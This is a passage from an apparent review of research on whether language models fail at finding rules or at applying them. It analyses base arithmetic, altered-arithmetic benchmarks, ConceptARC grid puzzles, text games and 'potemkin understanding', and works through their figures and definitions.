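Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Inductive or Deductive?*, reached a similar conclusion with tasks in which they could also tell the model the true rule. Their main task was adding two-digit numbers in different bases. In base 8 the digits stop at 7 and each place is worth eight times the one to its right, so 36 + 33 = 71. (6 and 3 make nine, which is one eight and one left over.)

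GPT-4 did the sums after being given the base, eight solved sums, or both. In a fourth condition, it saw the eight solved sums and wrote a Python program for the rule, which a computer then ran on the new sums.

| Base | Told the base | Told the base, eight examples | Eight examples only | Own program, run by Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.0% | 57.6% | 25.5% | 100% |
| 9 | 69.7% | 71.7% | 26.8% | 100% |
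| 10 | 99.9% | 86.0% | 54.5% | 100% |
| 11 | 55.1% | 54.0% | 26.4% | 100% |
| 16 | 81.9% | 86.2% | 43.1% | 100% |

Cheng and colleagues compare GPT-4 applying a rule the researchers supply (the first column) with Python applying a rule GPT-4 supplies (the last column). Only the last column is perfect, so they conclude that applying rules is harder than finding them.

The two middle columns complicate this. In both, GPT-4 saw eight examples and had to do the sum itself, and the only difference was whether the prompt named the base. Naming it roughly doubled accuracy in base 8. The base 10 result is even clearer. GPT-4 can certainly add in base 10, but it scored 54.5% without the name, so it must often have settled on the wrong base, or on none. GPT-4 therefore often failed to find a rule while answering, even though it found the same rule every time it wrote a program.

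The examples contained enough information to identify the rule, so they don't explain the models' failure. The paper's sample prompt includes the sum 76 + 76 = 174. Six and six make twelve, and a final digit of 4 means that eight has been carried, so the base is 8. If the learner knows that the rule is addition in some base, this one sum is a teaching set.

A smaller experiment measures more cleanly how well a model applies a rule. Cheng and colleagues ran code in Python and had GPT-3.5 work out the results of the same code. Python's results were all correct, while GPT-3.5 got 93% right in base 10, 40% in base 8 and 15% in base 11. Since the same code gave correct results in Python, GPT-3.5's errors can't come from a wrong rule.

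Some of the other evidence for poor application is weaker. In one task, GPT-4 was told the direction of each object in a room and had to give the object's coordinates. With the ordinary compass directions and no examples, it scored only 12%, but eight examples raised this to 100%. The expected answers put each object against a wall, and the sample prompt without examples doesn't include this requirement. GPT-4 may have placed the objects somewhere else along the right direction.

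The perfect scores for programs also depend on the model. Claude 3 Sonnet got 71% in base 8 when the prompt named the base, but the program it wrote got 0%, so in that base it was worse at finding the rule than at following it. Many of the program scores are exactly 0% or 100%, which would happen if a single program answered all the questions for a rule. In that case, GPT-4's 100% in base 8 would show only that it found the base once, however many sums the program solved.

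### Nine ways to alter arithmetic

In *MATHEMAGIC* (2025), O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues used a larger test, which they revised in 2026, and reached the opposite conclusion. They took simple calculations from a well-known set of school mathematics problems and changed the rules of arithmetic in nine ways. The table shows what each change does to 123 + 10, which is normally 133.

| Change | Example | New answer |
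|---|---|---|
| swap operators | "+" means "×" | 1230 |
| swap two digits, in the question and the result | 1 and 2 trade places | 133 |
| reverse the digits of each number and of the result | 321 + 01 = 322 | 223 |
| rotate the digits of each number and of the result | 312 + 01 = 313 | 331 |
| add a constant | add 5 | 138 |
| negate the result | | −133 |
| keep only a remainder | divide by 11 | 1 |
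| replace the first number with a trigonometric value | cos 60° + 10 | 10.5 |
| write the result in another base | base 8 | 205 |

Each question comes in two versions. In one, the rule is hidden and the model sees up to 512 solved examples. In the other, the prompt also describes the rule in words. O'Brien and colleagues generated 405 questions from each of five random seeds, 2,025 in all. The table gives accuracy for three of the models. (Its last column comes from the paper's first version, whose other figures differ slightly from the revised ones.)

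| Model | Hidden, no examples | Hidden, 512 examples | Given, no examples | Given, 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8% | 87.7% | 83.7% | 96.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8% | 51.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 47.3% | 71.4% | 76.9% |

Qwen2.5 72B, an openly available model from 2024, did far better with one sentence describing the rule than with 512 examples. GPT-5 learned more from examples and did slightly better with 512 of them than with the description alone. It did best with both, which suggests that the description was sometimes open to misinterpretation.

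These figures allow a rough estimate of how often each step succeeds. Suppose a model gets a hidden-rule question right only if it finds the rule, and that once it has found the rule, it applies it as reliably as when the prompt supplies it. Dividing the second column by the fourth then gives the rate of finding the rule. By this estimate, Qwen2.5 72B found the rule 63% of the time and applied it correctly 82% of the time, while GPT-5 found it 91% of the time and applied it correctly 96% of the time. The same calculation for GPT-4 in Cheng's experiment gives a rate of between 37% and 63% for finding the base, far below the 100% we would expect from its programs.

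The effect of giving the model the rule varied widely between rules, which the averages don't show. With 512 examples, Qwen2.5 72B got 30.7% of the trigonometry questions right when the rule was hidden and 99.6% when the prompt gave it. For reversed digits, the scores were 24.9% and 85.3%. But when the rule was to convert the result to another base, the model got 36.0% right with the rule hidden and only 43.6% with it given, so applying the rule was the main obstacle. This rule is the closest to the one in Cheng and colleagues' main task, and both studies found that models have trouble even when they are given the rule.

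### One sum, with the rule hidden and given

Suppose the altered rule swaps the digits 1 and 7, and the question is 12 + 5. The model has to change 12 to 72, add 5 to get 77, and then change each 7 to a 1, which gives 11.

When the prompt gives the rule and says that it also applies to the result, an answer of 77 means the model left out the last swap, and an answer of 17 means it reverted to ordinary arithmetic. In both cases, assuming the model understood the description, it failed to apply a known rule.

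With the rule hidden, the prompt might show two examples:

- 10 × 3 = 270
- 81 − 1 = 80

The first comes from 70 × 3 = 210, with the digits of the result swapped. (The paper's sample prompt leaves the answer at 210, which contradicts the paper's definition of the rule.) The second comes from 87 − 7 = 80. It doesn't rule out ordinary arithmetic, which gives the same answer.

An answer of 17 is now much harder to interpret. The model might have ignored the examples, but it might also have inferred that multiplication gives nine times the usual result and other operations are normal. That rule fits both examples and makes 12 + 5 equal 17. An answer of 77 could mean that the model found the true rule but forgot the last step, or that it inferred the wrong rule, "swap the digits in the question only". The wrong rule would give 210 for the first example, which doesn't match, but a model could still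 settle on it if it checked candidate rules carelessly.

A third example, 5 + 6 = 77, would rule out the idea that only multiplication has changed. It would also rule out the idea that only the digits in the question are swapped, since that would leave the answer at 11. A model that still answered 17 would have either misread the examples or failed to use them.

### Right answers by accident and wrong answers for good reasons

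For 400 of the 2,025 questions, the altered answer equals the ordinary one, which is why models scored nearly 20% with neither a rule nor any examples. The digit swap in the table of nine changes is one such case, since 123 + 10 is 133 under both sets of rules. Without these questions, no model scored above 0.4% before seeing examples, and Qwen2.5 72B's score with 512 examples falls from 51.3% to 44.1%.

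Models can also be right by accident, which distorts the comparison between finding a rule and applying it. Rotating the digits of 52 by two places leaves it unchanged, so a model can ignore the rule and still answer many rotation questions correctly. Qwen2.5 72B's score on rotation didn't improve with more examples, and it fell when the prompt stated the rule. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model that expects a change may alter a number that should stay the same. If so, the model's higher score with the rule hidden didn't come from finding or applying the rule better.

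A second check addresses the opposite problem, where the scoring marks an answer wrong even though it follows from a rule that fits all the examples. A language model translates the answer's explanation into Python, and the answer is credited if that rule fits what the prompt showed. This raised GPT-5's accuracy after one example by up to 59 points, but the gain shrank quickly and had almost disappeared at 16 examples. Most of GPT-5's apparent failures after one example were therefore reasonable guesses, while those after 16 or more were real errors of some kind. This problem barely affects the comparison with 512 examples, because hardly any rival rules remain by then.

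### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Models may fail because some rules conflict with what they already know. This would explain why Cheng and O'Brien both found failures, but not why they attribute them to different steps, since Cheng's bases and O'Brien's altered arithmetic both conflict with prior knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested the explanation by replacing the operators with letters, so that a model might see "5 A 4" and have to work out what A means. With eight examples, Qwen2.5 72B got 96% of these questions right, compared with 29% when a familiar operator had taken on another operator's meaning.

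Familiar rules also interfere with applying a new one. GPT-4 added almost perfectly in base 10 but much less well in bases 8 and 11, even when it was told the base. A counterfactual rule is therefore harder both to find and to follow, and the rule determines which step is affected more. Negating a result is easy, but a model can easily overlook that the rule requires it. Addition in base 8 is easy to describe, but the model has to carry differently at every step.

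The models might also have treated the strange examples as mistakes and ignored them. To test this, O'Brien's group built prompts in which every example followed a different rule. With 64 such examples, Qwen2.5 14B used ordinary arithmetic in 44.5% of cases, compared with 14.5% when the examples shared a rule. So the model responded to a consistent pattern even where it failed to work out the rule.

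Hints about the rule's form account for more of the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues told models that the task was addition in an unknown base, which leaves only a short list of candidate rules. They acknowledge that the search would become far harder without such a limit. O'Brien's hidden-rule prompts gave only the hint that mathematical notation had changed. A model had to consider changes to operators, digits and results, along with the details of each, so its hypothesis class was much larger.

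But the hint alone doesn't explain the perfect programs, because GPT-4 had the same hint when it answered directly from eight examples and got 25.5% in base 8. Writing a program must itself have helped. A program commits the model to one rule for all the sums, and writing it gives the model a reason to work out the base first. A program could even contain a loop that tries each base against the examples, and Python would then help find the rule as well as apply it.

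The age of the models explains less than one might expect. Qiu's and Cheng's main results come from 2023 versions of GPT-4, while O'Brien's include GPT-5, from 2025. The largest gaps between hidden and given rules are in Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o-mini, which are much closer in age to GPT-4 than GPT-5 is. GPT-5 is better at both finding and following rules, and its gap is smaller.

Newer models still benefit from help with finding rules. Zhu (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles in *Think Through a Bottleneck*. In the baseline method, a model wrote code, saw which examples it got wrong and revised it. In Zhu's method, the model first wrote down a rule, and a separate call that couldn't see the earlier reasoning turned it into code. This raised the first-attempt score from 51.9% to 60.6% for GPT-5.5 and from 54.4% to 62.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Asking for a rule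 within the same conversation helped much less. Both methods ran the code on a computer, so the improvement must have come mainly from better rules, or better code for them.

Two other studies also find failures at different steps. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) reports that models could recognise the strategy behind a sequence of moves but could not continue the sequence correctly, especially when the next move depended on more than the latest one. *RuleForge* (2026) had models write programs that draw scenes obeying a visual rule, working either from the true rule or from their own description of it. It reports that recovering the rule remains a major bottleneck. The rules in the first study are hard to carry out over many steps, whereas in the second a program does the drawing, although the model must still turn the rule into correct code.

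### When Python does the deduction

The three groups also use the word "deduction" for different things. Qiu's group asked GPT-4 to apply its own rule to new cases. In Cheng's experiment, the researchers gave the model a true rule to apply. O'Brien and colleagues did the same in their main comparison, but then added an analysis that used "deduction" in another sense.

That analysis covers only the wrong answers from the hidden-rule condition. A language model translated each explanation into Python. O'Brien's group defines the "induction" score as the share of rules that match the true rule, and the "deduction" score as the share that reproduce the examples in the prompt when run as code. With 512 examples, Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.6% for induction and 91.2% for deduction, and GPT-5 scored 0.0% and 99.2%. The group concludes that models apply their own rules reliably but mostly fail to find the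 right ones.

As described, the deduction measure tests only whether the model's rule is consistent with the examples, because Python, not the model, applies the rule to them. A learner checks for this consistency when choosing a rule, so it is part of induction. The measure also leaves out the new sum, where the model had to apply its rule and gave a wrong answer.

Taken literally, the scores would support the opposite conclusion, but they would also conflict with an induction score of 0.0%. A rule that reproduces 512 examples is very likely to be right about the next sum too, so if 99.2% of GPT-5's wrong answers came with such a rule, GPT-5 must usually have found a good rule and then misapplied it. The results after one example are just as strange, since 92.6% of wrong answers supposedly came with the true rule, although one example can hardly ever identify it.

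The numbers would make sense if the induction score counted rules that fit the examples and the deduction score counted rules that lead to the model's own answer. The induction score would then fall steeply, as it does, because many wrong rules fit one example and almost none fit 512. This reading would also agree with the earlier check, which credited many wrong answers after one example and almost none after 16. The deduction score would then mean that GPT-5's answers nearly always follow from its explanations.

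Even on that reading, the evidence that models apply rules well would be weak. The translating model received the whole explanation, usually including the working for the new sum and the final answer. Suppose a model states the digit-swap rule for 12 + 5, skips the last step and answers 77. The translating model could write code that swaps the digits only in the question. That code would reproduce the answer, so a slip in application would count as a wrong rule.

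Qiu's design avoids this problem because it fixes the rule before the model sees the new case. A rule written in code is also easier to compare with the true rule than one written in words, which may need a human judge, as in some studies of grid puzzles. To settle the dispute over altered arithmetic, researchers could have one model write a rule from the examples, run that rule in Python, and give the same rule back to the model without the examples. Python's accuracy would measure how well the model found the rule, and the difference between Python's accuracy and the model's would measure the model's errors in applying it. The model should also answer directly from the examples, because its direct answers may not use the rule it writes down.

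### Answers without a rule

All these comparisons assume that a model answers a new case by finding a rule and then applying it. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) give reasons to doubt this in *MIRAGE*. They showed models five examples of a rule for changing short lists of digits, such as turning [A, B, C] into [B + C, B + C, C]. They then asked the models either to state the rule or to work out a new case.

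With lists of three digits, GPT-4o stated the rule correctly 41% of the time but got 68% of new cases right. Claude 3.5 scored 44% and 79%. The arithmetic was simple enough that most of the models could do it almost without error, so misapplying a rule had little effect on these scores. If the models had answered by finding a rule and applying it, they should have been able to state the rule about as often as they got the answer right, except when a wrong rule gave the right answer.

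Li and colleagues found that models did better when an example resembled the new case. For instance, [3, 3, 7] → [10, 10, 7] helps with [3, 4, 7], whose correct output is [11, 11, 7]. A model could produce that output by adjusting the earlier one, without finding a general rule. Like the nearest-neighbour method on bit strings, this works best close to the examples. In one comparison, asking for a rule first lowered accuracy on new lists from 76% to 56%. Loo and colleagues saw a similar but smaller drop with GPT-4.

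The link between stating a rule and using it may be weaker in models than in people. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tested rule-finding in text games. The correlation between how well players stated the rules and how efficiently they completed the tasks was 0.54 for models and 0.85 for people. Models could sometimes succeed just by repeating what had worked in the examples.

If a model works partly by similarity, a large gap between the rule-hidden and rule-given conditions still shows that the model could have used the rule but didn't have it available when it answered from examples. The gap doesn't show that the model had settled on a different rule.

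### Finding a rule without having to use it

Another approach is to ask a model only which rule is true, without having it apply the rule. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (Zhang, Aycock and Miyao, November 2026) does this with the grammar of 195 natural languages. A model sees sentences in an unnamed language with English translations and answers a multiple-choice question, such as whether numerals come before or after nouns. It doesn't have to translate anything or build a new sentence. The correct answers come from Grambank, a database of grammatical features compiled by experts.

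The first difficulty was that the models recognised the languages. Given 16 sentence pairs, the three models correctly named between 59% and 80% of the languages. With up to 128 pairs, shuffling the translations so that they no longer matched the sentences barely changed how accurately the models answered grammar questions. They seemed to be recalling the grammar of languages they already knew, so a correct answer was not evidence that they had found a rule.

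Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the letters of languages written in the Latin alphabet with a cipher, which almost eliminated recognition of the languages. Correct translations now mattered. With 128 pairs, shuffling the translations lowered the scores of the two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, by between five and six points. But much of the benefit came from another shortcut. The models tended to treat the unknown language as if it had the same grammar as the language of the translations. Japanese, for example, puts the verb last. With Japanese translations, Gemma 4 misclassified 74% of the languages that don't put the verb last as ones that do, compared with 15% when it saw no translations.

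The researchers also tested the two open models, without a cipher, on 24 languages that none of the three models could identify, and asked about every available feature. Always choosing the most common answer among the world's languages would have scored 74.8%, and neither model beat that. On questions where that answer was wrong, Gemma 4's accuracy fell from 41.0% with only the language's name to 36.7% with 16 sentence pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that induction is hard by itself.

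The result supports O'Brien's side of the dispute, but it doesn't completely exclude misapplied rules. In one Hausa example, "watanni uku" means "three months", but its word order is "months three". When the cipher hid the language, Qwen3.6 matched the two phrases word by word and concluded that the numeral comes first, as in English. It chose this wrong rule because it misread an example that contradicted it.

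Some questions may also have been unanswerable from the sentences provided, because nobody chose those sentences to illustrate particular features, as they would for a teaching set. Even a perfect learner might have failed on some of them. Zhang and colleagues propose asking linguists to mark which features can be inferred from a sample of sentences, and pairing their task with its converse, in which the prompt states a grammatical rule and the model has to apply it.

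## Correct answers from unintended rules in grid puzzles

A model can also give the right answer while following the wrong rule, and scoring only its answers counts that as a success. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, measured how often this happens in grid puzzles by asking models for both an answer and a rule. When OpenAI's o3 read the puzzles as text, about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that the designers hadn't intended or that didn't fit the examples. With images, the opposite problem was more common, with o3 often stating the intended rule but producing the wrong grid.

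### A rule and a grid for every puzzle

The puzzles, a simpler variant of the ARC puzzles, come from *The ConceptARC Benchmark* by Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023). Each puzzle gives example pairs of grids, called demonstrations, and the solver has to apply their rule to a test grid. Each puzzle centres on one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Every concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, which makes 480 test grids in total. Beger and colleagues count each test grid as a task.

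The team tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025. In the text version, each grid was a table of digits from 0 to 9 that stood for colours, and in the image version it was a picture. The models had to state a rule in words and then give the finished grid, which counted as correct only if every cell was right. In some runs they could also use Python. The team compared the models' answers with ones that Moskvichev and colleagues had collected from people, who saw images.

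Beger and colleagues sorted the rules by hand into three categories. A *correct-intended* rule captures the concept the designers had in mind. A *correct-unintended* rule fits all the demonstrations without capturing that concept. An *incorrect* rule fails on at least one demonstration. They regard correct-unintended rules as a departure from the abstractions people use, not as mistakes.

### Four rules for one puzzle

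In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects and keep the rest. Claude and a human participant both stated this rule. Gemini instead sorted the objects by size, broke ties by the digit for each colour, and removed the first two. Its rule fits every demonstration but gave the wrong test grid. o3 proposed removing every object of the smallest size, which doesn't fit all the demonstrations. *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*, a poster by Beger, Fu and colleagues on the same research, shows another case where the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects and o3 proposed deleting every region that touches the edge of the grid. That rule fails on two demonstrations, but o3's test grid was correct.

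The demonstrations therefore rule out o3's rules but not Gemini's, so they aren't a teaching set for a learner that considers Gemini's rule. Adding one more demonstration could make them a teaching set for that learner. Suppose it contains four objects, from top to bottom: a red one with 6 cells, a blue one with 2, a green one with 5 that touches the left edge, and a yellow one with 3.

| Rule | Removes | Keeps |
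|---|---|---|
| top and bottom objects (intended) | red, yellow | blue, green |
| first two by size (Gemini) | blue, yellow | red, green |
| all objects of the smallest size (o3) | blue | red, green, yellow |
| all regions that touch an edge (o3, poster) | green | red, blue, yellow |

Each of the four rules gives a different result for this grid, so showing the correct output would rule out the three unintended rules. The grid would also make a good probe question, because a model's output would show which of the four rules it was following, provided it applied the rule correctly.

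An unintended rule gives a wrong answer only if its output differs from the intended rule's on the test grid. In another puzzle, the grids are rows of colours and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the least frequent digits and return the second smallest of them, which gave the right answer on the test grid. For the row 3, 1, 2, it would have returned 2, although the middle digit is 1. A person looking at the same row as green, blue and red squares would be unlikely to think of this rule, because the colours have no numerical order.

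Moskvichev and colleagues acknowledged that a few puzzles allow shortcuts, but they expected the variety of puzzles within each concept to stop a program from solving most of them that way. Variety protects less against a model that finds a new shortcut for each puzzle than against a single shortcut that works on all of a concept's puzzles.

Some unintended rules relied on the digits that represented colours, for instance by letting the colour with the higher number overwrite the other. To find the bottom shape in a stack, Claude looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. Other rules treated each demonstration as a separate case, like the long formulas in Batzoglou's tests. In one puzzle, the only plausible answers were a line at the top and a line on the right, so a model that missed the concept could still be right about half the time.

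### Answers and rules compared

The table compares o3's grids with its rules when it ran with medium reasoning effort and access to Python. The counts are out of 480 tasks in each version and are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, right grid | 264 | 76 | 23 | 0 |
| Text, wrong grid | 11 | 61 | 42 | 3 |
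| Images, right grid | 98 | 27 | 15 | 0 |
| Images, wrong grid | 94 | 62 | 156 | 28 |

On text versions of the puzzles, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, slightly more than the 73% that people got right on their first attempt. With three attempts, people averaged over 80% on every concept. But o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule for 99 of its 363 correct grids, or 27%. The share was about the same for Gemini and 19% for Claude, though both solved fewer puzzles. For people it was about 7%. o3 stated the intended rule on only 57% of the tasks.

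Most of o3's 117 wrong grids in text seem to reflect inductive errors. Only 11 came with the intended rule, so o3 rarely found the concept and then failed to apply it. Another 61 came with rules that fit every demonstration. If o3 was following those rules, it chose the wrong one among several that fit, as GPT-3 may have done with the minimal sets. The other 42 classified rules contradicted a demonstration, so o3 must have checked them badly or not at all.

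The intended rule was usually among those o3 could consider. Across all its text runs, which varied in reasoning level and access to Python, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 412 of the 480 tasks, including 137 of the 205 for which it had not done so in the run shown in the table. On those 137 tasks, o3 missed the intended rule because it preferred another, even though the intended rule was in its hypothesis class.

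With images, o3 got 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule on 40.0% of the tasks. It stated the intended rule but got the grid wrong on 94 tasks, and got the grid right but stated some other rule on 42. Claude and Gemini also did better on rules than on grids. Claude got 14.4% of the rules and 6.9% of the grids right, and Gemini got 23.5% of the rules and 5.8% of the grids right.

Many of those 94 wrong grids probably began with misreading the picture, though they look like deductive errors. The team found visual errors, such as a wrong grid size, a misplaced object or a confused colour, in 49% of o3's image answers and 77% of Gemini's. A model that misreads the test grid can apply the right rule correctly and still give the wrong output. Formatting causes a similar problem in text. Claude stated the intended rule with about 64 of its 216 wrong grids, but the team rechecked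 its answers and found that about 20 of the wrong grids were correct except for their format.

### How far to trust a stated rule

These comparisons depend on models using the rules they state. Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid was consistent with its stated rule and found a match in 92% to 98% of the cases they could judge, depending on the model and the version. They apparently accepted a flawed grid if it was a recognisable attempt at the rule. With images, o3 paired the intended rule with a wrong grid on almost 20% of the tasks, yet they judged its rules and grids to match 97% of the time.

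A match between a rule's output and the model's grid is also weak evidence that the model used that rule when the grid is correct. If the top and bottom objects are also the two smallest, Gemini's rule and the intended rule produce the same grid, so we can't tell from the grid which one the model used. A match is stronger evidence when an unintended rule predicts a particular wrong grid. Such predictions also make it possible to reconstruct a program from wrong grids alone.

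The models wrote the rule before the grid, so they could have followed that rule when producing the grid, as GPT-4 could have in the "wudsy" experiment. They had also reasoned at length before writing either, and the stated rule is part of the answer, not a record of that reasoning.

A stricter test would give the rule to a solver that hadn't seen the demonstrations. Moskvichev and colleagues describe an earlier ARC study in which people working this way from others' written instructions solved the puzzle about 88% of the time. Researchers could also apply each rule to the puzzle's other two test grids. That wouldn't catch every shortcut, since Claude's rule about the stack of shapes would have worked on all three grids.

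The labels themselves depend on judgement. Four team members independently labelled 192 rules, and on average two of them agreed on 84.8%. Cohen's kappa adjusts this figure for chance:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected if the annotators had assigned their labels at random, at the same overall rates. Here κ was 0.70, which implies a c of about 0.49. Random disagreement of this size is unlikely to turn equal rates into 27% and 7%. A bias could have more effect, because the wording of a rule often gives away its author. People wrote more about objects and shapes, while models wrote more about cells, rows and values.

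It can also be hard to tell a different concept from an unusual description of the same one. In an "inside and outside" puzzle, Gemini's rule turned a magenta cell black if it bordered a black area that reached the edge of the grid. If the intended rule is to remove magenta objects outside a shape, the two rules agree on thin objects but differ on a solid three-by-three square, where Gemini's rule would leave the centre cell magenta. A demonstration with such a square would distinguish them. But if a roundabout rule were equivalent to the intended one, as the P3 programs `+-o` and `o` are to each other, the model would have the right concept in teaching theory's sense, although its description might still be "unintended" by the team's standard.

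A model's rule for a puzzle can also change from one run to the next. The team ran each model three times on 48 of the tasks, in text and without Python. The overall percentages were stable, but the rule received the same label in all three runs for only 54% to 56% of the tasks. If o3's labels had varied at random, with the same overall frequencies, about 25% of the tasks would have had matching labels. The puzzle therefore strongly influenced what kind of rule o3 stated but often didn't determine it. One run is enough to estimate how common unintended rules are across many puzzles, but not to tell which rule a model would usually choose for a particular puzzle.

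### The comparison with people

The gap between 27% for o3 and 7% for people is less certain than it looks, because people saw colours while o3 saw digits, and someone working from tables of digits might also have used their numerical order. Beger and colleagues reply that nobody has tested this, and that their argument doesn't depend on it. Other researchers have taken high scores on the same digit version of ARC as evidence that models use humanlike abstractions, and the unintended rules undermine that inference whatever people would do with digits. This is a good reply, but it doesn't make the direct comparison between people and models more reliable.

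When o3 was given images, 30% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. These results are also inconclusive, because o3 could use Python to turn the images back into numbers.

The human data are also incomplete. Moskvichev and colleagues asked people for a rule only after a correct solution, so there are no rules for wrong grids. For 18.8% of correct grids, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. Excluding those grids raises the human figure from 7% to about 9%. If all of them came from unintended or incorrect rules, the figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, because people can solve a puzzle properly and explain it badly, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points.

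A preliminary experiment with GPT-5.2, a newer model, gives separate evidence that the digits matter. Beger and colleagues replaced each digit in the public ARC puzzles with a symbol, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1. This preserves every pattern in the grids but removes the numerical order. In two runs on the first version of ARC, accuracy fell from 77% to 63% and from 81% to 67%. On the second version, it fell from 23% to 17% and from 23% to 13%. They suspect that training on ARC puzzles has made models depend on the usual digits. But as with GPT-3 and the words "Apple" and "Banana", accuracy alone can't show whether the model lost a shortcut or found the new symbols harder to work with.

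### Stating a rule and acting on it

Asking for a rule and a grid in the same reply may make the two agree more than they otherwise would. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026), the set of text games from the previous section, avoids this by scoring the two separately. In one game, the player must defeat a guardian with the right weapon. The guardian's class determines the weapon's size and the guardian's role determines its colour, but the player must infer this from accounts of earlier battles.

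The accounts serve as a teaching set. If they showed only that a ranger who is a prophet requires a large red weapon and a captain who is a chirurgeon requires a short purple one, the player could not tell whether class determines the size or role determines both size and colour. The researchers therefore include guardians that share one attribute and differ in the other. Six of the nine combinations appear in the accounts, and the player faces the remaining three.

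A player could also win by trying every weapon, so the score rewards winning in few attempts. If trying everything takes n attempts and the player wins on attempt t, the efficiency is

(n/t − 1) / (n − 1).

Efficiency equals 1 for a win on the first attempt and 0 for a win on the last. With five possible weapons, a win on the third attempt scores 0.17. (The paper's worked example gives 0.42, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The final score is the success rate multiplied by the efficiency of the successful games. The researchers used a language model to grade the stated rules, and it agreed with two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

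The correlation of 0.54 between the models' two scores comes from six models and eight games. In the four games where the hidden rule determined which steps to take, it was 0.36. The correlation of 0.85 for people comes from only seven players. The models' correlation may also overstate the connection between stating a rule and using it, because a stronger model would tend to do better at both even if its actions didn't depend on its stated rule.

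Some models played fairly well but could not state any part of the rule. In a game where one role overrides the usual choice of weapon, Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 0.60 for its play and 0 for the rules it stated. Zheng and colleagues attribute results like this to copying, which is easy when there are few weapons and the right one often appears in the accounts.

They tested this by varying how much of the teaching set two of the models were given. In several games, scores rose until the accounts were sufficient to identify the rule and then levelled off, as expected if the models were inferring it. In the game where class decides whether role affects size or colour, scores peaked while the accounts were still incomplete and then fell. These scores followed the success rate of a player who picks at random from the weapons in the accounts, so the models were probably copying weapons from the accounts.

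In the games, players also made the opposite error of knowing the rule but acting on it badly. GPT-5.4-mini did better when it only had to name the right weapon or steps than when it had to play the game. People who had worked out the rule also sometimes wasted moves by mistyping a name or going to the wrong place.

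## Questions that expose human misunderstandings but may miss a model's

A model may define a concept correctly and still be unable to use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models to define literary, economic and psychological concepts. The models gave correct definitions 94% of the time, but often misjudged examples of the same concepts or wrote faulty ones. The team concludes that exams designed for people aren't valid tests of models, because models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people don't.

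The theoretical part of this argument follows from the definition of a teaching set. The measurements are harder to interpret, because a model that had the right concept but sometimes misapplied it would produce many of the same results.

### Why exams for people can be short

People tend to misunderstand a concept in only a few of the many possible ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables (instead of 5, 7 and 5) will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake.

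Mancoridis and colleagues formalise this as follows. Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An *interpretation* is a function f that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f\*, is correct, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people hold. A *keystone set* is a minimal set S of strings from X such that, for every f in F_h,

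if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*.

This is the definition of a teaching set for f\*, with F_h as the hypothesis class, except that an examiner asks for the labels instead of supplying them. ("Minimal" only adds that no question is unnecessary.) An examiner who only wants to know whether someone has the right concept therefore doesn't need questions that tell every pair of hypotheses in F_h apart.

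The table shows four interpretations of "haiku" that people might hold and two that only a model might.

| Interpretation | A: the definition "lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | B: 5-7-5 poem about a forest | C: 5-8-5 poem about a pond | D: 5-7-5 poem about taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | in | in | out | in |
| person: lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | out | out | in | out |
| person: 5-7-5 and about nature | out | in | out | out |
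| person: any three short lines | out | in | in | in |
| model: accepts the definition, and any three short lines | in | in | in | in |
| model: correct, but rejects poems with the word "forest" | in | out | out | in |

Among the first four interpretations, question A is a keystone set by itself, since the definition matches only the correct interpretation. C and D form another, but only together, because C alone doesn't rule out "5-7-5 and about nature" and D alone doesn't rule out "any three short lines".

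Neither keystone set works for all six interpretations. The model that accepts any three short lines passes A, and the model with the odd exception passes A, C and D. Adding B would catch that exception, but not a similar exception for some other word. In general, if S leaves out any string x, the interpretation that agrees with f\* everywhere except on x passes S. If the learner's class contains every such interpretation, the only teaching set for f\* is all of X.

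Passing S therefore can't prove such a learner has the right concept. It can still be evidence if the questioner has reason to think odd exceptions are rare. But that is an assumption about the learner's prior, and an exam's success with people doesn't justify it.

Mancoridis and colleagues say a model has *potemkin understanding* when it passes a keystone set despite interpreting the concept wrongly. They state that keystone sets are valid tests of models if models and people have the same possible interpretations. A weaker condition is enough, because the set only has to rule out the wrong interpretations that models can have, whether or not people share them.

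The framework also doesn't distinguish a slip in applying a concept from a misunderstanding of it. It defines an interpretation as a fixed function, so a model that knows the rule for haiku but miscounts the syllables of one poem has a wrong interpretation. In the terms of the first section, inductive and deductive errors both count as misunderstanding.

### Defining a concept and using it

The benchmark covers 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 game theory concepts and 11 psychological biases. The keystone set for each concept was a single question asking for its definition. The team judged about 211 of the 224 definitions (94.2%) correct. They then tested each model on three kinds of task, using the concepts it had defined correctly.

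- Classifying: the model says whether an example is a true instance of the concept.
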